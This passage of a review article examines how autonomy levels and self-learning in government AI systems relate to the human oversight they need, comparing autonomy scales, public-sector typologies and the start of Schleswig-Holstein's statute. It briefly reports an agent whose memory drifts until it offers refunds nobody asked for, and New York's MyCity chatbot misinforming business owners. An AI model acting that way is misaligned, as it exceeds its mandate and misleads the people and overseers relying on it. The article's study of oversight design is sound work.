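# Self-learning and autonomous AI in government: how far a system's autonomy determines the oversight it needs

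## What autonomy, self-learning and oversight mean in a government system

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, score risks, draft letters and, in some services, issue decisions that no official has read. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, surveyed 36 of its member countries and found that 35 use AI in at least one area of government (*Adopting and governing AI in government*, 2026). These systems differ in how much they do without a person, and some keep changing after an agency starts using them. The idea that a more autonomous system needs more oversight appears in several laws, policy frameworks and scholarly works. Testing that idea requires fixed definitions of "autonomy", "oversight" and "self-learning", which writers often conflate with autonomy.

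### One benefits office, run four ways

A hypothetical office that pays housing benefit receives a thousand claims a week and has bought an AI system to help with them. At its least autonomous, the system only ranks files. It scores each claim for likely errors, and officials open the highest-scoring claims first and decide every claim themselves. The office could go further and let the system draft decisions on whether to grant each claim and how much to pay. An official then signs or changes the draft. When an official rejects or changes the system's output, this is called an override.

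With more autonomy, the system could issue decisions itself, and the claimant would receive the letter before anyone at the office had seen the case. This is a fully automated decision, meaning one that has legal or similar effect and is issued without any person taking part. Or the office could hand the whole case to an AI agent, which is a system that pursues a goal through several steps using software tools and is usually built on a language model. The agent would write to the claimant about a missing payslip, check the address against the population register, calculate the amount, pay it and answer any complaint that followed.

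A system's autonomy level is how much it decides and does without a person starting, approving or correcting each step. A ranking tool has less autonomy than an agent, and published scales divide the range between them into finer levels.

A system can have more influence than its formal role suggests. Gerrits's *Soul of a new machine* discusses software that recommended which convicts could get parole. Officials usually followed the recommendation, and in Gerrits's account a machine gains agency when people act on its output. The ranking tool in the benefits office has some of this power too, because if staff can get through only six hundred files a week, its score determines who has to wait.

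### Who acts, and whether the rule changes

A self-learning system changes its decision rule after deployment in response to new data, without a person writing the change. By contrast, developers train a locked model once and then leave it unchanged in use, so it always applies the same rule to the same input. A system's autonomy level does not indicate whether it will treat next month's claims as it treats today's.

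Not all machine learning systems keep learning once they are in use. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) points out that machine learning involves two algorithms: a training algorithm, which finds a pattern in past data, and the finished model, which applies that pattern to new cases. Training may have ended years before the model is first used on a claimant, in which case the model is now fixed. Many people nonetheless mistakenly call any machine learning "self-learning". Gerrits uses "self-learning algorithms" for predictive machine learning in general, and a speaker in Computer Weekly applied the word to AI as a whole, on the ground that AI does not consist of handwritten code.

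Auditors have also mixed up the terms. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit announced that it had found no "fully self-learning algorithms" in central government. *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) explains self-learning in an endnote as the gradual discovery of new correlations in new data. The court's news page about the same audit (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) instead explains the term as algorithms that "implement policy without human intervention". That second explanation describes autonomy, and it is hard to reconcile with the audit's own count, in which 29 of 86 algorithms took automated decisions, so the finding makes sense only as a statement about learning.

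Definitions like these determine which systems a rule covers. New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems in 2018. Levy and colleagues report that its members spent several months failing to agree on what to study, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted as such a system.

A system can be autonomous, self-learning, both or neither. The Dutch Cultural Heritage Agency uses a decision tree, a chain of simple if-then rules, to decide which owners of listed buildings may have a grant. It acts without an official and does not learn. The Dutch foreign ministry uses an algorithm that sorts visa applications into likely successes and complex or risky cases, which an official then checks. This algorithm only advises, and since the audit found no algorithm that learned without people, it changes only when people change it. The benefits office's ranking tool would learn but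 only advise if it adjusted its scores every night from the errors officials found that day, while officials still decided every claim. If it could also suspend payments by itself, it would both learn and act autonomously.

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* also lists autonomy and "degree of adaptiveness" as separate ways of distinguishing systems, and some legal definitions of AI mention adaptiveness. The distinction matters because, if oversight depended on autonomy alone, the Dutch grant tree would get close oversight and a ranking tool that updates itself every night would get little.

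### Five ways a system can change in use

If the benefits office runs a locked model, the software does not change, but the claims it handles still can. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system handles, or in how the features of those cases relate to outcomes. For example, if rents in the city double, a locked model keeps applying a rule that fitted the old rents.

Scheduled retraining addresses drift by replacing the model at intervals. For example, the office might install a version trained on newer claims every January, after staff have had the chance to run the old and new versions side by side. This is a borderline case of self-learning. The new rule is learned from data, but people decide when to replace the model and can reject the new version, and the model stays locked between updates.

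Online learning updates the model continuously from the cases it handles. Unless the office builds in a check, claims are scored by versions of the model that nobody has tested. Online learning can also create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. If officials investigate only high-scoring claims, they find errors only among those, and the model gets no evidence about the errors it missed.

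An AI agent can change while its model stays the same. Agents often store notes on earlier cases and use them in later ones. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from experience, distinguishes methods that update the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from methods that change only the stored experience, skills or prompts. Stored experience alone can have a large effect. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent running on the language model Mistral Large, with its weights frozen, saved verdicts and corrections from finished tasks in an external memory. It succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that used a fixed reference store.

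An agent's memory can also deteriorate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes slowly distorts them, and *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that starts offering refunds nobody asked for. An inspector who compared the benefits agent's model file with last year's would find the two identical and could miss such changes.

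The remaining way a system can change is through its supplier. If an office uses a language model through a company's service, the company may replace the model with a newer one. The system is not self-learning, because it has learned nothing from the office's claims, but it now applies a different rule to claimants. Governments are exposed to this risk. The OECD describes their reliance on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and notes that some prefer models they can host themselves, partly to depend less on one vendor. When the Netherlands Court of Audit examined three algorithms closely, outside providers managed two of them. The officials in charge assumed that the providers had proper controls but could not promptly show that they did. These findings show that governments depend on suppliers, but not how often suppliers replace the model in a running service.

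### Forms of oversight, by timing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. To intervene, they need to understand enough to notice a problem and have enough control to act on it. The British government's AI playbook, summarised in the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, asks for "meaningful human control at the right stage", and the stage chosen determines what the overseer has to know.

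Approval before use requires the most foresight. Whoever approves the benefits system in March has to predict how it will treat claims in November, including kinds of claim that nobody has submitted yet. Tests on old claims give some basis for that prediction if the model is locked, but a model that learns online will have changed by November into a version the approver never saw. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment.

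When a human is in the loop, an official must approve each decision before it takes effect. She needs enough time and enough knowledge of the claim and the law to reach her own view, but she does not need to predict what the system will do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve.

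Live monitoring with a stop control puts a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. If a benefits office sends a letter only after an official clicks "approve", no letters leave when the official goes home ill. If each letter instead waits a day and then goes out unless the official stops it, the same absence lets every letter through. The screen and the person may be identical in both offices, and even a routine click counts as a gate as long as nothing can leave without it. The person on the loop has to know what normal operation looks like and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, needs a signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one. This is harder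 when the system's normal operation keeps changing.

Review on appeal begins with one person's complaint, often months after the decision, so people who never complain get no review. The reviewer has to reconstruct which facts the system used, which rule it applied and, where the rule changes, which version was in force on the day of the decision, but does not have to predict anything.

A periodic audit examines many decisions together and can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as refusals that fall mostly on one group. It comes too late to prevent errors in those decisions, but Baum and Laux observe that delayed review of this kind affects the system's future behaviour, for instance by triggering retraining. The auditor needs logs of what the system did and, if it learns, a record of the state it was in at the time. Eleven of the 36 countries audit systems after deployment.

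An office can mix these forms, with officials approving every refusal while the system issues grants under monitoring. It should also use the term "human in the loop" carefully, because it has a further meaning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, where it can refer to people whose input trains the model further. The Dutch auditors used it for people's part in the learning process. Both meanings apply in a benefits office with online learning, because an official who overrides a refusal corrects that case and also changes how the system treats later ones.

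### What public bodies owe that companies mostly do not

People who claim benefits can't switch to another benefits office if they dislike its software, the way bank customers can switch banks. Levy and colleagues say that in local government in the United States, people with the least money deal with public agencies most, partly because they have fewer private options, and that they often encounter algorithmic systems without notice or any way to opt out.

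A public body also needs legal authority for what it does. The Law Commission of England and Wales wrote in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that public law developed to hold human officials to account. In its view, it is still unclear whether a body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. New Zealand has no overarching law or standard on the matter either, and its justice minister has asked the country's Law Commission (2026) to review the issue.

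Public bodies also have a duty to give reasons, so that citizens can understand and contest their decisions, as *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) explains. European Union law imposes this duty in general terms. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) takes from administrative law the principle that the reasons that count are those the body relied on when it decided. It also cites the legal scholar Cobbe's distinction between explaining how a decision came about and giving the reasons for it. A list of the forty variables behind a score helps explain how a decision came about, but it does not tell a claimant why the law denies her the money.

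In *Case 2 Unjustified Denial of a Licence* (2026), a worked example from Austrian law, an authority must give its reasons when it issues a decision. Without them the decision is unlawful, and the authority cannot supply them on appeal. An office whose model changes nightly therefore has to store its reasons on the day of the decision, because the model that produced it will have been replaced by the time of an appeal. According to the companion piece *Case 1 Denial of a Bonus* (2026), the court must make its own findings on appeal regardless of whether the authority used a deterministic algorithm or machine learning.

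Equal treatment constrains how officials apply a rule as well as how they word it. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) cites *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a neutrally worded ordinance because officials had refused laundry permits to more than 200 Chinese applicants and approved nearly every white one. A self-learning system can produce unequal treatment without any prejudice, since two claimants with identical facts may get different answers if the system changes between their applications. Legislatures change rules too, but they publish the date of the change. Greater accuracy would not solve these problems by itself, and *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for a public agency.

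### The kinds of evidence

Whether oversight should rise with autonomy is partly a conceptual question, and scholars and standards bodies have built scales to answer it. Statutes, court rulings and official guidance show what oversight governments require, but not whether it works. Mathematicians have proved limits on what anyone can predict about a system that keeps learning, under assumptions that a real office may not meet. Researchers have measured, mostly on simplified tasks, how well people supervise machines and how they cope when a model changes while they are using it. Field studies and public inquiries examine real claimants and officials, though an inquiry usually starts because something has gone wrong. Inventories record which systems governments run, and tests of AI agents provide early evidence about the most autonomous systems.

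## Scales of autonomy and typologies of government AI

A rule that ties oversight to autonomy works only if officials can tell how autonomous a system is. Engineers have written scales of autonomy since the 1970s, first for remotely operated machines and more recently for AI agents. Public administration scholars have also classified government AI by autonomy, usually alongside other properties.

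### From undersea vehicles to cars

Many of today's scales descend from a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles by the MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. They distinguished ten levels. At the lower levels, a computer offers options or recommends one, and the human acts. At level 5, the computer carries out its choice if the human approves. At level 6, it announces its choice in time for the human to stop it, so the human moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the human afterwards. Later scales mostly leave out how much the computer tells the human, although this matters to a benefits claimant who wants to know why her payments stopped.

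In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave each of four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) its own level of automation, because a single number does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. A benefits system might fetch every payslip and register entry by itself but leave the decision and the payment to an official. It would score high on gathering information and low on deciding and acting, and an average would hide that difference.

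The best-known modern scale is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. At level 1 one automated function helps, and at level 2 several functions work together while the driver stays engaged. A level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A level 4 car needs no driver under specific conditions, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), three things separate these levels: how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the advanced driving tasks, and how much human oversight remains as a fallback. A car's level therefore holds only for the conditions its makers specified. The same would be true of a benefits system that settled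 single tenants' claims by itself but passed every shared-custody case to an official.

Governments have begun to adopt such scales. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has written three levels of automation into a statute, and Ukrainian recommendations for the public and private sectors, *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), include a matrix of autonomy levels.

### Three scales for AI agents

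Driving is one well-understood task, whereas an AI agent can do whatever its tools allow. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what remains for the user to do. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers mean an agent to operate without user involvement. To isolate it, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's role:

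- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The two divide the work and proceed in parallel. If the agent meets a paywall it reports this, and the user decides whether to get the article. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
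- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences along the way. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent makes contact only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval.
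- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent works around every obstacle by itself. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues recommend different levels of autonomy for different tasks, with level 1 for high-stakes work that takes expertise and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions such as closed test environments. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

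Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapt the driving levels to agents in general. At A.0 the agent can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or group that directs it. At A.1 it performs a single automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight. At A.2 it performs a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3 it does most of the work but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider this undesirable unless the agent's effects are fully contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned with what people want.

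Besides autonomy, they use three other dimensions. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, reached only through people, or physical. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals the agent generates for itself, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Their profiles show why autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. They place both AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools at autonomy level A.3. But AlphaGo's efficacy is E.1, because it can affect only a game, while the language model reaches E.3 because it can operate a computer.

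Some earlier scales assumed that autonomy grows with ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Morris and colleagues, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent and expects the higher levels to arrive as AI becomes more capable. In July 2026 a group at the oil company ExxonMobil separated the two completely. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, point out that an employee may be perfectly able to do a task alone and still need a manager's approval. They give every system two ratings:

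| Level | What the system can do | What the organisation allows it to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Run single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that people define | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or another safeguard |
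| 4 | Turn a goal into an open-ended series of steps | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring itself and adapting | Act within policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits the level of permission it can be given. They then judge whether the risk at the highest level allowed is acceptable, given the possible impact, how reversible the actions are and who would answer for a failure. If it isn't, they lower the permission until it is. If the system is still too risky at the lowest level, they send it back for redesign.

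The company has applied this to two of its systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its agents has level 3 capability, but together they can pursue a goal such as "find and fix data gaps", so reviewers rated the whole system at level 4. They allow it only level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but is allowed only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

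These two cases show that the reviewers could reach a decision and give reasons for it. Zheng and colleagues say the cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates, incidents or comparison with systems approved another way. The judgments are also debatable. Zheng and colleagues count the data repairs as reversible when explaining why the system may act at all, but stress the damage the repairs could do when explaining why it may not act alone.

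### Typologies for public administration

These scales describe the relation between an agent and whoever directs it. In government, the person most affected is often someone else, who may not know that AI is involved. In *Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector*, Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández (2024) therefore classify AI by both autonomy and visibility, which is how aware users are of the AI when they interact with it. They expect visibility to fall as agencies build AI more deeply into other systems. They also add self-learning, which in their view existing typologies do not specifically address.

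To illustrate the four combinations, they searched the 710 entries in the US government's public list of federal AI uses. They dropped internal tools, such as spam filters, and entries whose descriptions were too technical to classify. They favoured remaining cases that clearly fitted one combination, and took each from a different agency.

The Department of Education's chatbot, Aidan, answers questions about federal student aid, such as how much someone still owes on a loan. Students can see on the website that Aidan is AI, and most answers reach them without staff review, so Huang and colleagues rate it high on both visibility and autonomy. Aidan keeps records of conversations to improve later ones. They warn that with no checkpoint between Aidan and its users, flawed data could lead it to give inaccurate or biased answers on a large scale. They suggest that people step in at regular intervals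 or in certain situations.

The Department of Veterans Affairs uses a medication safety system that recommends treatments to primary care providers based on laboratory results and past drug reactions. The system is visible to those providers, and its autonomy is low because they make the decision. According to Huang and colleagues, its algorithms learn from human corrections, such as when someone tags a recommendation as invalid. This creates a risk that the system will absorb the biases of the people who correct it.

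The Department of Homeland Security's Person-Centric Identity Services assembles a person's immigration history from scattered biographic and biometric records. It is embedded deep in other systems and matches records with little human intervention, so it has low visibility and high autonomy. Huang and colleagues expect its errors to become harder to detect and correct as it learns, because officials will lose track of how the matching has changed.

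The fourth case, the Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determinations system, is the most similar to the benefits office's ranking tool. It screens applications for disability benefits and picks out those that will very probably succeed and have medical evidence readily available. Staff handle these first and make the final decisions. Huang and colleagues rate the system low on both dimensions. They worry that nobody could tell whether a bad outcome came from the model, from a prejudiced employee or from the way the agency organises its decisions. They add that self-learning may be unnecessary in some systems of this kind.

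If they are right, human involvement changes both what can go wrong with a learning system and how much can go wrong. In both low-autonomy cases, some of the expected problems come from the people involved. An agency that based its oversight on autonomy alone would concentrate on Aidan and the immigration records, and might never examine what the medication system was learning from clinicians' corrections.

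The evidence for this is thin. Huang and colleagues call their results preliminary and say they relied on official documents with limited information. They propose interviews and more cases in each category. With only one case per combination, a reader can't tell whether a problem comes from the combination or from that particular system. They also chose cases that clearly fitted the typology, so they did not test it on hard ones. "Visibility" also means different things in different cases. The medication system is visible to clinicians, but a patient may never learn that it exists.

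The most serious gap is that Huang and colleagues did not check whether any of the four systems changes its decision rule in use. They describe self-learning as the ability to adjust a model's parameters and weights, which any machine learning model does during training. Aidan's stored conversations could feed a nightly update, but they could equally go to engineers who retrain the chatbot once a year. The disability system builds on data from completed claims, but a locked model would too. Their account of learning therefore describes what could reasonably be expected to happen if these systems learned.

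In *Artificial intelligence in government*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022) derived their typology by clustering 69 terms that often occur together in studies of AI. Its three dimensions are operational fitness, epistemic alignment and normative divergence, which roughly concern how a system fits standard procedures, clear criteria for knowledge, and society's expectations, respectively. Autonomy is not one of the dimensions, but their background discussion uses it, along with the ability to self-modify, to tell systems apart. They suggest that machines which alter their own architecture, without new training data or explicit programming, arguably form a separate class of risk, because people may be unable to reconstruct why they behaved as they did.

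A typology from June 2026 starts with a test for which technical differences matter. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, count a difference only if it changes what a system means for public values such as accountability or non-discrimination. Five types pass:

- Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, like the software that determines eligibility for benefits in Florida and Texas.
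- Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, but experts can still inspect them. The tool that scores families for risk of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one.
- Black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect.
- General-purpose systems, such as large language models, have broad training that usually takes place at an outside supplier. New York City built its MyCity chatbot on such models, and it wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.
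- Agentic systems pursue goals through a series of actions. The authors' example is Bürokratt, a chatbot that Estonia is upgrading so that it can query government data by itself.

In Rystrøm and colleagues' typology, only the step to agentic systems has much to do with autonomy. A hand-coded system can refuse a benefit with no official involved, while a black-box model may only advise. Rystrøm and colleagues reject typologies based purely on a system's role in a decision, because a system that "suggests" might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of argument, and an official needs different skills to check each. For agents, which are at the top of their list, they consider reviewing outputs afterwards no longer enough, and someone has to monitor the system while it works and interrupt it if necessary. They leave systems that learn continually to future research.

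They also applied the typology to their own field by coding 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 50 (55%) gave too little detail to place the system they studied in any of the five types. Another problem was mismatch: 31% used one type of system to motivate the work and then studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than their system supported. The papers studied black-box systems most often (19 papers), and none studied an agentic system.

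These rates are probably too low, because a second coder could remove a criticism but not add one, and removed 20 of 148. On the other hand, the second coder always knew that a colleague had already found fault, and the team did not measure how often two coders would agree when working separately. Choosing papers by citations also favours older work, which partly explains why agents are absent. Even so, a finding about "AI in government" from these years is most likely based on a model that produces a score, and may not hold for an agent that handles a whole case.

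In *AI-Driven Public Services*, Nosikov (2025), a political scientist at Saint Petersburg State University, divides responsibility according to a system's autonomy, using a pyramid of six roles. At the top, the AI is a captain with full authority to decide. Below that, it is a navigator that proposes a finished solution for a person to approve, an adviser that sets out options, or an observer that watches for warning signs. Next comes a workforce that does laborious tasks under an operator's review, and at the bottom is a routine assistant with no part in decisions. Nosikov adds three grades of risk (high, limited and minimal) to account for the consequences of an error, and recommends that governments classify every system by both autonomy and criticality.

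Nosikov ranks the roles of AI systems by how close they come to the decision, so a system that only warns officials ranks above one that processes thousands of documents for them. Zheng and colleagues do the reverse, ranking systems that act above systems that advise. Nosikov built the model from legal analysis and from cases that led to further cases. This is a sensible way to find roles, but it cannot show whether the ranking allocates responsibility well.

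### When autonomy already means less oversight

Several of these definitions make it partly circular to say that a more autonomous system needs more oversight. Huang and colleagues define autonomy by the level of human control and oversight while a system operates, with more intervention meaning less autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) describes it as the absence of direct, real-time human intervention. Under these definitions, the claim means that a system with less oversight needs more oversight. It is also hard to follow as a rule, because each check that an office adds makes the system less autonomous.

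Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that higher autonomy can be achieved only by reducing the frequency and strength of external direction or oversight. They later recommend stronger oversight for more independent agents, with periodic review at A.1 and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent at A.4. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because an A.5 agent with a supervisor would no longer be an A.5 agent.

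Their advice makes sense if "oversight" means different activities in the definition of autonomy and in the advice itself. In the definition, it means officials approving each step, which they do less as an agent becomes more autonomous. Testing before use, audits and appeals are not part of the definition, so an office can strengthen them while its officials approve less. Live monitoring is harder to classify, because the upper levels of the scale partly depend on it. On this reading, an office that stops approving each decision must put other checks in place. That claim could be wrong, because the other checks might miss what an official would have caught, or the decisions might be too trivial to need checking.

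Feng and colleagues offer another solution by treating autonomy as a design decision. The office keeps the agent's abilities, tools and environment constant and chooses how much the user takes part. Researchers can then vary autonomy. For example, they could run the same benefits agent at levels 3 and 4 and count how many claims it wrongly refuses at each level.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system, which limits their scale's usefulness for government. If claimants deal directly with an AI benefits agent, they are its users. The agent could consult the claimant at every step, and so rank low on autonomy, without any official ever seeing the case. Because user involvement is separate from public oversight here, using the scale to decide how much oversight the agent needs is not circular, but the scale also doesn't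 measure the oversight the benefits office is responsible for.

The test that Feng and colleagues propose also fits badly with their own definition, because it measures what an agent can do, which they set out to keep separate from autonomy. An evaluator would run an agent without help, add help in stages until it succeeded, and assign a level according to the help it needed. An agent that succeeded alone would get level 5 even if its designers had built it to ask permission before every payment.

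Zheng and colleagues avoid this confusion by rating capability and permission separately. In their procedure, the organisation first considers the risk, whether people can undo the system's actions and who will answer for them. It then allows only as much autonomy as those conditions support, whereas the usual rule starts with the system's autonomy and adds oversight to match. A benefits office that cannot reverse a wrongful refusal before a tenant loses her home would have to keep an official in the process, however capable the system was.

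In this account, autonomy still affects the kind of oversight a system needs. At the third level, a supervisor can catch a bad action as it happens. At the fourth, people have to set the right goals and limits beforehand, and failures come mostly from mistakes in that design. This version of the idea is no longer circular, but it depends on whether people can foresee enough to write those limits, which is hardest when a system changes afterwards.

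### One benefits office on three scales

None of the three agent scales was written with housing benefit in mind, but each claims to be general enough to cover it. The four versions of the office's system would come out roughly like this, if the user or principal is an official:

| What the system does | Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (A.0 to A.5) | Zheng and colleagues, permission (1 to 5) |
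|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks files every night | 1 for the claim, 5 for the ranking | A.1 | 2 |
| Drafts decisions for an official to sign | 4 | A.3 | 2 |
| Issues decisions in straightforward cases | 5 | A.4 | 3 or 4 |
| Handles the whole case as an agent | 5, or 4 if it asks when stuck | A.4, or A.5 if nobody steps in | 4 or 5 |

The scales differ most in how they rank systems that draft documents for an official to sign. Feng and colleagues rank a system by how little it leaves the official to do. An official who only signs is an "approver", which puts the system one step from the top. Zheng and colleagues rank it by whether it acts on the world, and since a draft changes nothing until somebody signs it, the same system is one step from the bottom. Nosikov would call it a "navigator", the second-highest of six roles. A law that required close oversight "from level 4" would therefore cover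 the drafting system on one scale and exempt it on another, even though the software and the official's work would be the same.

The ranking tool raises a different difficulty, because its autonomy rating depends on where its task begins and ends. Officials do nearly all the work of deciding a claim, but the tool puts a thousand claims in order by itself every night, and nobody approves the result. A supplier that wanted a low rating would naturally describe the task as deciding claims.

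When the system issues decisions by itself, the permission level depends on whether a wrong refusal is reversible. Level 3 is defensible if we consider only the payments, which an appeal can restore, but a wrong refusal may also cost the claimant a tenancy that an appeal cannot always restore.

If the office let the system learn from each day's cases, no entry in the table would change, because the official would still sign the same drafts and the system would still issue the same kinds of letter. Zheng and colleagues include adaptation only at the top of their capability ratings, and say that organisations more concerned with learning could add levels for it. Other writers treat learning as part of autonomy. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* cites Shrestha, for whom autonomous AI differs from automated AI because it both decides by itself and learns from its environment. By that definition,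 the Dutch grant system would be automated rather than autonomous, because it decides without an official but never learns.

### Levels or dimensions

Disagreements like these led the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, to argue against using levels. In a 2012 report on autonomy in military systems, a task force of the board concluded that the many existing scales gave designers little help and that competing definitions confused the people who buy and use the systems. It objected that levels focus attention on the computer, when results depend on how people and the computer share the work. Assigning one level to a whole system also implies that all its functions are equally autonomous, although it may navigate by itself while a person selects the target, and this division may change during a mission. The board recommended asking instead which decisions to assign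 to the machine and which to people at each stage.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, raise a similar objection in AI governance. They propose tracking every system along three dimensions: its authority to decide, how independently it operates, and how responsibility for the results is distributed. An algorithm that scans bank transactions without supervision and flags suspected fraud for a person is independent but has little authority. If the bank lets it decline transactions, its authority increases while its independence stays the same, and Engin and Hand argue that it then needs stronger safeguards.

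Engin and Hand's best argument concerns systems whose role changes without anyone reclassifying them. An office may introduce a tool as advice, and its staff may gradually stop disagreeing with it, which gives the tool authority that nobody granted. Engin and Hand suggest watching for thresholds, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. A hospital could track how often clinicians override a diagnostic system and respond when the rate falls.

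Engin and Hand want to keep legal categories for AI but base them on measurements, with thresholds that regulators can move as evidence accumulates. Doctors similarly measure height and weight on continuous scales, then use fixed values of the body mass index to decide who counts as overweight. Engin and Hand accept that rules which change too quickly create uncertainty, and that categories remain essential for practical decisions.

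Levels have other advantages. Zheng and colleagues chose a small number of them because lawyers and risk managers have to apply the ratings as well as engineers, and they avoided tying the levels to particular models so that the definitions would last. Public bodies have a further reason to use levels, because a claimant needs to know whether she has a right to a human decision. She can use the answer "yes, if the system issues refusals by itself", but not a position on three moving dimensions. Engin and Hand themselves mention that changes to the diagnostic thresholds for autism altered how many people received the diagnosis. Similarly, if a regulator moved a threshold for oversight, some claimants would gain or lose a protection although nothing about their own cases had changed.

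The dimensions are also hard to measure, and Engin and Hand concede that validated measures do not yet exist. For independence, they suggest combining the share of decisions a system makes without approval, the range of actions open to it, and its capacity to modify itself. This at least includes self-modification, which the permission levels omit. But a combined score could hide an increase in self-modification, because an office could switch on nightly learning, take away some of the system's powers and report the same score.

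The two approaches can work together in a benefits office. The law can set a fixed threshold at a visible event, such as a refusal that no official has approved, and the office can keep measuring what happens on either side of it. Suppose officials changed one in five of the system's draft decisions in January and one in a hundred by December. The system's level of autonomy would be the same on every scale. The drafts may have improved, or the officials may have stopped reading them, and the override rate alone cannot show which. To find out, the office could have officials decide a sample of claims without seeing the drafts, then compare their decisions with the drafts.

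## Laws and rulings that set duties by degree of automation or by self-revision

Since March 2022, the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has had a law that sorts AI systems in its administration into three levels of automation and sets duties mainly by level, with more control required at the higher ones. France's Constitutional Council focused on learning instead. In 2018, it barred public bodies from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unchecked.

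### Three levels in a statute

The state government proposed the law in September 2021 as part of a larger digitalisation act. Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (2021) says in its reasons that early experience with fully automatic and self-learning algorithms had revealed opportunities and risks. The government saw a problem in algorithms changing, because this might affect decisions in unforeseeable ways. It wanted the law to make identifiable people responsible for those decisions, and it cited the precautionary principle as grounds for acting early.

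In February 2022, a parliamentary committee recommended adopting the bill, with the Social Democrats and the SSW, the party of the Danish and Frisian minorities, abstaining. *Bericht und Beschlussempfehlung des Umwelt-, Agrar- und Digitalisierungsausschusses* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2022) sets the government's draft beside the committee's version. The committee changed only one word in the part on AI, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz (IT Deployment Act). Parliament amended the law in December 2023, so the version in force may differ from the committee's text.

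That text defines the levels as follows:

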